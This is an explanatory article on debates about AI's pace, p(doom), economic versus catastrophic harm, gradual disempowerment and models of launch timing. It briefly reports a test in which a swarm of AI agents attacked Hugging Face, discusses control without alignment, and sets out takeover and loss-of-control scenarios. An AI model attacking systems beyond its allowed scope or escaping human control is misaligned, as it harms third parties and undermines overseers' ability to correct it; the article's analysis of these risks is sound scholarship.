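# Views on fast AI deployment and beliefs about catastrophic and economic risk

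## What is meant by fast deployment, economic risk and catastrophic risk?

The debate over the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is about how quickly companies should build more capable AI systems, release them and get the rest of society to use them. A second debate is about whether AI will put people out of work, and whether it could kill large numbers of people or leave humans without control of their future. Many people don't fit the division between optimists who want speed and pessimists who want a slowdown, though commentators often treat the two debates as one. Some of the executives who have warned publicly about human extinction run the companies that build the most advanced systems, and some of those companies' sharpest critics regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Most of the companies, campaigners and survey respondents in the dispute are American.

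### Three speeds

"Fast AI" can refer to the speed of any of three processes. Frontier development is the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist. Deployment is putting a system into use, either within the company that made it or by releasing it to customers. Diffusion is the spread of AI through firms, governments and daily life after release, and its pace depends at least as much on users as on developers.

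"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar distinction. It separates invention (creating new methods), innovation (making products) and diffusion (wider social uptake). Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. The next version of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

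These processes can run at very different rates. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity, whose productivity benefits did not appear in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. For AI, the essay cites a study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but their use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are two years old, so they illustrate the gap between trying a tool and relying on it but are a less reliable guide to its current size.

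Which speed matters most depends on where a person thinks the harm arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think both benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, so they regard the speed of progress in AI methods as not directly relevant to AI's effects on society. An incident in July 2026 complicates that view. During a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This counts as deployment only if the term includes use inside a company, and a slower release to customers would not have prevented the attack.

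Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, wants AI's medical benefits soon but the next jump in capability later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, citing the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He says this does not mean halting training. The essay opens with his hope that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and with his father's death from an illness that became curable a few years later. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but described a different approach, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, which would combine fast development with slow deployment.

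### Kinds of harm

Economic disruption covers job loss, falling wages, inequality and financial instability caused by AI. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of major institutions. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

An existential catastrophe does not have to kill anyone. A common definition, which the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* quotes to criticise those who use it, includes any outcome that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Permanent rule by machines would qualify even if everybody survived. An engineered pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential if civilisation recovered.

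People use the terms "economic risk" and "catastrophic risk" loosely. Amodei lists loss of control over AI, its misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and "serious economic disruption" as separate risks. But his example of the damage a more capable swarm might do is a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that takes over the internet at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. He measures that harm in money, even though a loss of control causes it.

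### p(doom)

Researchers and commentators often summarize their view of existential risk as a single number, p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but people who agree on everything can still give somewhat different numbers because they answered different questions.

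"Doom" can mean different things. The best-known figure comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which half the respondents gave a probability of doom of 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the question covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects AI to push humans aside without killing them would give a high probability in answer to that question, but a low one if asked about extinction alone.

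For some of the survey's questions, respondents also had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will eventually exist. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part partly for that reason. The assumption can change the answer a good deal. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that such machines will arrive this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, the researcher's overall probability of catastrophe this century is 0.5 × 0.10, or 5%, so the same researcher could answer 10% or 5% depending on whether the question assumes the machines will arrive this century.

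Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on the period they cover. A person can give 1% for the next ten years and 20% for the next two hundred without contradiction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who answered the survey and regretted it, complained that its scenarios did not specify when such AI would arrive or how it would kill people.

The hardest ambiguity is what a risk estimate assumes governments and companies will do in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI systems and how societies govern them, and so rejects the idea that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, a p(doom) is incomplete without its assumptions about those choices. For example, someone might expect a 4% risk under strict regulation and 20% without it. If she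 thinks the two futures equally likely, her p(doom) is 12%, but she could report 4%, 12% or 20% depending on what she takes the question to assume.

Katja Grace, who co-led the AI Impacts survey, still defends asking researchers about existential risk because it matters whether most of them consider it a concern. That modest claim seems right. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, so their estimates are better evidence of how worried they are than of how large the danger is. P(doom) covers only existential outcomes, so it doesn't measure what the same person expects for jobs or wages.

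### The public dispute of 2023

The argument took its present public form in the spring of 2023. In March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It raises economic and existential worries together, asking whether to automate away all jobs and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

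The proposed pause applied only to frontier development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that it would not affect products already on the market, and the letter looks forward to a long "AI summer" in which society enjoys the systems it has. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the companies had not paused development.

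In a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023, the signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and they classed that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of three leading laboratories also signed (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but no leader from Meta did.

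The sentence doesn't propose a pause or a rule, or set a date, so we can't tell from a signature how fast the signer wants AI to advance, only what they believe about its danger. Amodei, for example, signed it, but wrote in 2026 that slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023. In his view, the models of that time were so weak that studying them to learn how to control stronger ones would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

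Critics said that both documents drew attention away from harm already under way. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the pause letter had cited, replied to it within days in a statement for DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. They accused the letter of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This accusation is too strong, since the letter asked for watermarks on synthetic media and for liability when AI causes harm, but it did focus mainly on future systems. The four also objected to treating pace as the main question. They argued that AI development is a series of decisions driven by profit, and that the public has more to decide than how fast it should proceed. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold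 them accountable for the results.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that if the signatories of the extinction statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was further off, inequality and the loss of freedom deserved attention first. This argument assumes that anyone who believes the danger is near must want to stop. Several signatories evidently did not reason that way, though they may have been inconsistent. Fear of catastrophe may also speed up AI. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it and investors to fund it.

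The Future of Life Institute answered that present and future harms are "not mutually exclusive challenges". Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later tested part of this dispute in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but immediate harms still worried people more. In one experiment, the headlines seemed to make immediate harms look less severe, but a larger repeat found no such effect. This is decent evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry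 about only one kind of harm at a time. It doesn't address the complaint in Nature, which was about investors, governments and who dominates the conversation.

### Labels, and what a single line leaves out

Field describes an online debate that has turned tribal, in which people use "doomer" and "accelerationist" as insults, although some proudly call themselves accelerationists. A doomer believes that AI will probably or quite possibly end in disaster. An accelerationist wants AI progress to go faster, or at least not be slowed. A person can be both, because the first label describes a belief and the second a preference.

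In practice, the labels "doomer" and "accelerationist" describe people's views poorly. Amodei complains that his company is accused of "doomerism" for its warnings, yet he has used the word against others. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he thinks doomerism peaked in 2023 and 2024, in language close to religion or science fiction, but that the world was much closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023. An accelerationist can even favor slowing down. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, argues on accelerationist grounds for slowing frontier AI development, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

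People differ on at least three things: how much economic harm they expect from AI, how likely they think catastrophe is, and how fast they want AI deployed. A single scale from optimist to pessimist can't show these separately. Even if each could only be high or low, there would be eight possible positions, and the scale would show only two.

| Source | Economic harm | Catastrophe | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
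| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Dramatic disruption ahead | Loss of control is a serious risk | Pause frontier training, keep existing products |
| DAIR, 2023 | Already severe for workers and artists | A hypothetical that distracts | Wrong question; regulate the companies |
| Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute | Gradual, over decades, with inequality a likely cost | Prepare through resilience; doubts about superintelligence | No drastic intervention; diffusion is slow anyway |
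| Amodei, 2026 | A serious risk | A serious risk that good choices can shrink | Slow the frontier without halting it |

Hoes and Gilardi found a similar separation among the public. In their data, answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct factors, so they did not seem to measure a single level of worry. The immediate risks included bias and misinformation as well as lost jobs, so the result is only partly about economic harm.

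In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, views on the severity of catastrophic risk correlated strongly with views on when to build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research. So a person's fear of catastrophe is some guide to the speed they want. But his question about timing was about building these systems, not releasing or adopting them, and none of the nine statements he put to the experts mentioned jobs or wages.

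## How do people tell economic disruption from catastrophe?

People who worry about AI rarely say what would make a harm catastrophic rather than merely economic. They seem to use at least five tests: how large the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, whether institutions can correct it in time, whether anything like it has happened before, and whether people chose it or an AI system caused it on its own. Two imagined cases show how far the tests agree. In one, AI eliminates 20% of office jobs in five years. In the other, someone uses AI to engineer a pandemic virus that kills a hundred million people.

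### Five tests and two cases

Economic disruption and catastrophe are hard to compare by scale because one is usually measured in lost jobs and the other in deaths. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026), a survey of forecasts for the American economy, puts business and analytical jobs at about a fifth of the labor force. If only those jobs count as office work, losing 20% of them would put roughly 7 million people out of work, or 4% of the labor force. If they all kept looking for jobs, unemployment would rise from a little under 5% to a little under 9%, somewhat below its peak after the 2008 financial crisis. If half of all jobs count as office work, the same 20% loss would bring unemployment close to its peak in the spring of 2020. Either would be a national emergency, but far less severe than an event that killed a hundred million people.

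Job losses are also easier to reverse than deaths. Someone who loses a job can find another, and the government can replace some of the lost income. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The program shortened spells of unemployment by more than three months on average and raised participants' total earnings by over $18,000. Some of the damage would still last, since an accountant laid off at 58 may never work at the same level again. A pandemic's deaths are permanent, even if society as a whole recovers.

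Whether institutions can act in time depends on the speed of the harm as well as its size. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a common pattern in which a new technology brings new risks and society gradually adapts to them, though they add that this usually takes deliberate planning. In Britain, for example, collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and then fell, as did the number of smokers. Five years is short compared with those changes, but it's long enough to extend unemployment benefits or pay for retraining. A virus can spread around the world in weeks, whereas the first authorized Covid-19 vaccines came almost eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Most of the protection against an engineered pandemic would therefore have to exist before the outbreak.

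Precedent is less useful for telling economic disruption from catastrophe. Mass unemployment has happened often, but not because one technology eliminated office jobs. Natural pandemics have killed tens of millions of people, but nobody has deliberately caused one on that scale. A past example is good evidence that a harm is possible, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is impossible, especially when the technology is new.

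The test of cause separates misuse of AI from loss of control over it, but it doesn't separate economic harm from catastrophe. People are to blame for the pandemic and AI only helped, so under this test it belongs with other crimes, not with a disaster in which an AI system escapes its developers' control. The layoffs are harder to place because the loss of a fifth of office jobs results from many employers' separate decisions to cut staff, without anyone choosing the total.

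The most important test in the dispute over AI is whether institutions can correct a harm in time, partly because this affects the other tests. A harm caught early stays smaller and is easier to reverse.

### Dread and the unknown

People also sort harms by how the harms feel. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power, on qualities like how voluntary, familiar and deadly each was. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce them to two main dimensions.

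A hazard scores high on "dread" if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many of them at once, they didn't choose to face it, and its benefits go to others. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by scientists. Dread predicted better than "unknown" how risky laypeople considered a hazard and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths per year more closely.

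An engineered pandemic would probably score high on both dimensions. Layoffs are visible and familiar and don't kill many people at once, although workers don't choose them and much of the gain goes to others. This difference may explain why many people see the pandemic as a different kind of risk. But neither dimension measures how likely a harm is, so the difference doesn't show that people are right to worry more about the pandemic.

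*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI where it seems to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis. They are warier where it replaces human judgment or threatens their rights, as in surveillance. This resembles the concern about control in Slovic's idea of dread, but the link is an inference, since the review groups influences on opinion by person, context and technology. It also found almost no studies of artificial general intelligence. Most of this research is about AI products people can already use, so it's a poor guide to how they perceive a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines about existential risk are an exception.

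### Two pictures of AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to have time to correct AI's harms. They class AI as a "normal" technology alongside electricity and the internet, so they don't consider it trivial. Their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", describes what slows AI at every stage between a new method and its effects on society. For example, the health software company Epic made a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Failures like this give buyers and regulators reason to be cautious, which slows the spread of AI where mistakes do the most harm.

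Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to deal with harms that aren't prevented much as they dealt with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. New curbs followed, including circuit breakers that interrupt trading. The two also expect work to adjust. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. On this view, losing 20% of office jobs in five years is unlikely, and if it happened it would be a severe economic problem of a familiar kind. The reviewer for Jotwell points out that their argument for treating AI as normal leaves room for laws on current harms, including labor displacement.

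In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that their reasons for calm about jobs barely overlap with their reasons for calm about safety, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other. Their economic argument is that AI will diffuse slowly. Their safety argument relies mainly on control without alignment, which means restricting and monitoring what an AI system can do even if nobody has managed to give it the right goals.

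The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the first argument and rejects the second. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan summarize and dispute his answer in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson thinks AI has so far been normal for the economy: growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. But he fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many areas, because AI systems develop new abilities that their developers don't expect.

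Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against attackers, who don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They ask instead whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years, and because the tools were freely available, defenders used them to repair their own systems. An engineered pandemic would take materials, special equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments could therefore screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, and both steps would help even if the attacker never used AI. On this view, an engineered pandemic would still be a catastrophe, but ordinary policy could make it much less likely.

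That is a reasonable answer if governments take those steps. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record on such measures "underwhelming" and doubt the American federal government's competence to carry them out. The ability of institutions to prevent a harm is not very reassuring if they probably won't use it.

In the opposing view, AI improves faster than institutions can respond. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development and quickly overtakes its makers. He expects somewhat slower progress himself. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI smart enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives an even chance that it arrives by 2034. His median estimate is that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs ten years after AGI arrives, but will be obviously smarter than the top human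 geniuses in 90% of fields after only four. If so, superhuman AI would exist before employers had finished adopting human-level AI.

Alexander also gives a 50% chance that, within ten years of AGI, humanity passes a point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He calls this estimate "hand-wavey", and it rests on his other guesses, but he clearly defines what it would mean for people to lose the ability to correct AI.

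People who hold these two views would classify the same event differently. If AI eliminated a fifth of office jobs in five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to explain why diffusion had been faster than they predicted, but they could still treat the layoffs as an economic problem. On Alexander's numbers, the layoffs could mean that AGI had arrived and superhuman systems were close behind, which would make unemployment the smaller worry. The Hugging Face attack could likewise be seen as a containment failure that companies can fix with tighter controls, or as a warning that controls already fail on systems much weaker than those to come.

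The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Alexander argues that AGI could speed up its own adoption. A company that adopts computers has to hire technicians and security experts, but AGI could do that work itself and plan the staff's training. He accepts that regulation could still delay adoption for years. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

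Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their opponents often confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 later increased their use by choosing them automatically. The earlier figure shows that people can ignore a tool they already have, but it's weaker evidence about an AI system that needs no human user.

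Narayanan and Kapoor's reply on self-improvement is more important. They think that even if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, it would run into limits that better design can't remove, such as regulation, slow institutions and the time that experiments on people take. In September 2025, they thought researchers had many fundamental problems to solve before recursive self-improvement could happen. A year later, Amodei cited AI's growing ability to build its successors as a reason to slow down. He may be overstating that ability, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

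The two camps agree more about the near term. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), a joint statement by members of both camps, describes AI as a mostly normal tool until strong AGI emerges. It also predicts that AI systems will keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The remaining dispute is largely about whether people can learn much about what comes after AGI from how AI behaves before it.

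### What economists and AI specialists forecast

If AI advances faster than people can correct problems with it, its effects on growth and employment might be an early sign. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists and 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organizations to forecast the American economy under several scenarios. In the most extreme, called "rapid", AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenario specifies what AI can do but not how widely people use it.

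Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows what the median member of each group expected for 2050 if that scenario came true.

| United States | Recent level | Economists, 2050 | AI specialists, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual economic growth | 2.4% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | Under 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 45% | 40% |
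| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 80% | 80% |

Both groups expect changes that are large but have precedents. The share of adults in the labor force was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939. Both groups' median forecasts are far below the annual growth of about 30% that some researchers have discussed.

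The AI specialists and the economists disagree about how fast the economy will grow and who will benefit. The AI specialists expect growth to be 50% faster than the economists do, but they also expect more unemployment, a smaller share for workers and a lower income for the typical household. For the years up to 2030, the growth forecasts are close, at 3.7% from the AI specialists and 3.3% from the economists, so the groups differ mainly about what very capable AI would do over the following two decades.

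The economists gave a 61% chance to at least moderate AI progress by 2030, and the AI specialists gave 62%, so doubts about progress don't explain why the economists expect so little economic change. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists their reasons, including the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and computer chips. Karger and colleagues also found that more of the disagreement among forecasters was about the economic effects of AI's abilities than about the abilities themselves. That supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since someone can expect remarkable AI and still expect the economy to change slowly. But these are forecasts, and many of the economists relied on historical comparisons that the opposing view rejects.

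The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. So the results for AI specialists may not be typical of their field.

The economists' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Their combined individual forecasts for 2050 under rapid progress gave about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force. Several economists doubted that retraining and similar policies could keep pace with automation in that scenario. Some also named existential catastrophe, social collapse or war as possible drags on growth. A few of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts noted that the United States might no longer exist.

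A moderate growth forecast doesn't mean the forecaster thinks catastrophe is unlikely. An economist who sees a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the economy can still have a median forecast of 3.5% growth, because the median is only the middle of her distribution of possible outcomes. Researchers have to ask her about catastrophe separately to learn what she thinks about it.

### When people's labor is no longer needed

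The tests assume that people keep the power to correct economic harm. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues question that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve human interests partly because of laws and elections, and partly because these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. People have some bargaining power when they can withhold what these institutions need.

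If AI did most of the work and brought in most of the tax revenue, this need would weaken. Companies with few workers could lobby for rules that suited their AI systems, and a government funded mostly by their taxes would have less reason to listen to voters. AI-made media could also change what voters wanted. Each change would make the others harder to reverse. All of this could happen without anyone planning it or any AI system rebelling. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter in a textbook on AI safety, cites the paper for a similar idea, that some of the largest risks come from the combined effect of many systems on markets and democratic institutions.

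Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. They still need people to run the country, though, so the comparison shows only the direction of the effect.

In this process, each round of layoffs could look like economic disruption, with precedents and possible remedies, even as people became less able to demand those remedies. If they lost their influence permanently, the result would be an existential catastrophe.

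The forecasts stop well short of that. Even under rapid progress, both groups of experts expect workers to receive at least 40% of output in 2050 and more than half of adults to be in the labor force, so the economy would still need people. However, Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical model by the economist Anton Korinek in which growth after AGI could exceed 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. In such an economy, growth figures would not reveal that most people were losing their bargaining power.

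People without jobs aren't necessarily powerless. About 38% of American adults are already outside the labor force, and the retirees among them have plenty of political influence. Supporters of the disempowerment argument can reply that retirees live in a state that still depends on other people's work. No democracy has ever had to survive without that dependence, so retirees' influence is weaker evidence than it seems. The more convincing objection is that voters would have years in which they could see what was happening and still had the power to act. They could use that time to secure incomes, shares in AI companies or limits on AI in government.

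Economic harm could become existential by this route, but losing 20% of office jobs would be far from enough. AI would have to replace most human labor, and people would have to lose their political power before they used it to protect themselves. This argument is a reason to watch workers' bargaining power as well as their incomes, because a government could fully replace lost wages and still leave people with no way to insist that the payments continue.

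### Concentration of power

Power could become concentrated long before most people lost their jobs. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A small group with AI systems that could do those jobs would need far less cooperation, even if AI never replaced most nurses or builders.

Concentrated wealth alone wouldn't produce this result. The United States was still a democracy in 1939, when its wealth was as concentrated as the experts expect it to be in 2050 under rapid progress. But owners in 1939 needed a large workforce, and the government needed citizens to fight its wars. Extreme inequality would be more dangerous if those needs disappeared.

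A company might gain unusual power by keeping its best AI for itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and concentration of power was among the most common concerns. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The reasons included that a release would help competitors and that a company may earn more by using scarce computing power for research than by selling access. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing could replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. The sample was small, and the interviews aren't fully independent support for the concerns in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Douglas and Krueger also worked on that paper.

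Secret internal use is a problem for the idea that slow diffusion leaves time for correction. A company can use AI to build better AI without waiting for customers to adopt anything, and outsiders can't respond to a system they don't know about. One answer, based on Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument, is that the company would still depend on chip suppliers, electricity, investors and the law. Those are real limits, but they work only if someone outside the company notices the danger and is willing to use them.

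A seizure of power counts as a human choice under the test of cause. It has many precedents, and societies have usually recovered from dictatorship, often because rulers died, soldiers changed sides or other countries intervened. AI could make some of these events less likely, for instance by replacing the soldiers. Rule by a few people would count as existential under the broad definition if it were permanent, but not for someone who counts only extinction or rule by machines.

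## Is it consistent to want faster AI and expect a real chance of catastrophe?

It is consistent to believe that advanced AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and still want it sooner, if one also believes that success would be worth far more than what people have now and that waiting would do little to reduce the danger. Either of these last two beliefs may be false. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan overlooked this combination of views when they argued that executives who feared imminent extinction should shut down their data centres.

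Economists and philosophers have built simple models of the choice between faster and slower AI. These models show which beliefs a person needs in order to favor speed, and how much the answer changes when one of those beliefs changes. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is, because the modeller has to supply that number.

### The break-even rule

The simplest choice is between launching advanced AI today and never launching it. Give extinction a value of zero. Let V₀ stand for the value of the future without advanced AI and V₁ for its value if AI goes well. If the chance of extinction is p, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × V₁ on average. That is more than V₀ when

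p < 1 − V₀/V₁

If AI would make the future twice as good, the gamble is worth taking at any risk of catastrophe below 50%, but if it would make the future only 5% better, the risk has to be below about 5%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this rule to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He measures value in years of life and counts only people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who would die without it, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

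The 97% break-even risk depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be a third. It also falls if people care less about distant years than near ones. If they discount future years by 3% a year, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, his assumptions give a break-even risk of about 44%.

The rule also treats a gamble as worth its average outcome. By that standard, people should be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them. Bostrom accepts that few would take it, and in some versions of his model each extra year is worth less than the one before. The rule also assumes that extinction has a value of zero. Someone who fears that AI would keep people alive in misery should give that outcome a negative value, and so accept less risk.

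### Why the effect of delay matters more than p(doom)

Much of the argument, including the 2023 pause letter and Amodei's call for a slower frontier, is about when to build advanced AI, not whether to build it. Choosing between launching now and launching a year from now requires an estimate of how much the delay would reduce the probability of catastrophe, which the break-even rule doesn't provide.

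Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 60 million a year. Suppose that advanced AI would end these deaths if it went well, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people. A year's delay would then result in about 60 million deaths, and each percentage point of risk would amount to 82 million expected deaths. The delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

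Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous can still want it sooner if they expect a delay to reduce the risk less. Suppose Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and thinks a year of safety work would lower it by 0.2 percentage points. By her estimates, waiting that year would save 16 million expected lives and lose 60 million, so she favors speed. Ben puts the risk at only 2% but thinks the year of work would lower it by a full percentage point. He estimates that waiting would save 82 million expected lives, more than the 60 million lost, so he favors delay.

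The 0.7-point requirement is slightly too high, because people who die during the wait lose only a chance at a long life. The exact requirement is 0.7% multiplied by the chance that AI goes well, or about 0.6 points for Ana, and using it doesn't change either person's choice.

The example makes several other assumptions:

- Only people alive today count, and they count equally.
- AI that goes well ends ordinary deaths at once. If it prevented only half of them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.35 points.
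- A catastrophe kills everyone, and the whole risk comes at the moment of launch.
- Nothing else threatens humanity's survival during the wait.
- AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes, don't count.
- The delay changes nothing else. For example, no rival overtakes the developer that waits, and no compute overhang builds up.

Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions needs a different threshold. They still have to compare the losses from waiting with how much waiting reduces the risk, and they can't work out either from their p(doom) alone.

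P(doom) does limit how large that reduction can be. A person who puts the total risk at 0.5% can't think that a year's delay would cut it by 0.7 percentage points, so under these assumptions she should always favor speed. Someone whose p(doom) is above her break-even risk shouldn't want a launch today, although she might want one later.

Bostrom's own model of timing has the same structure. Let p₀ be the risk if the launch happens today, r the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

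t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this is negative. The table gives some of his results, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets out for a much wider range of cases. The yearly reduction is relative, so a 10% reduction in the first year takes a risk of 20% down to 18%.

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
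|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

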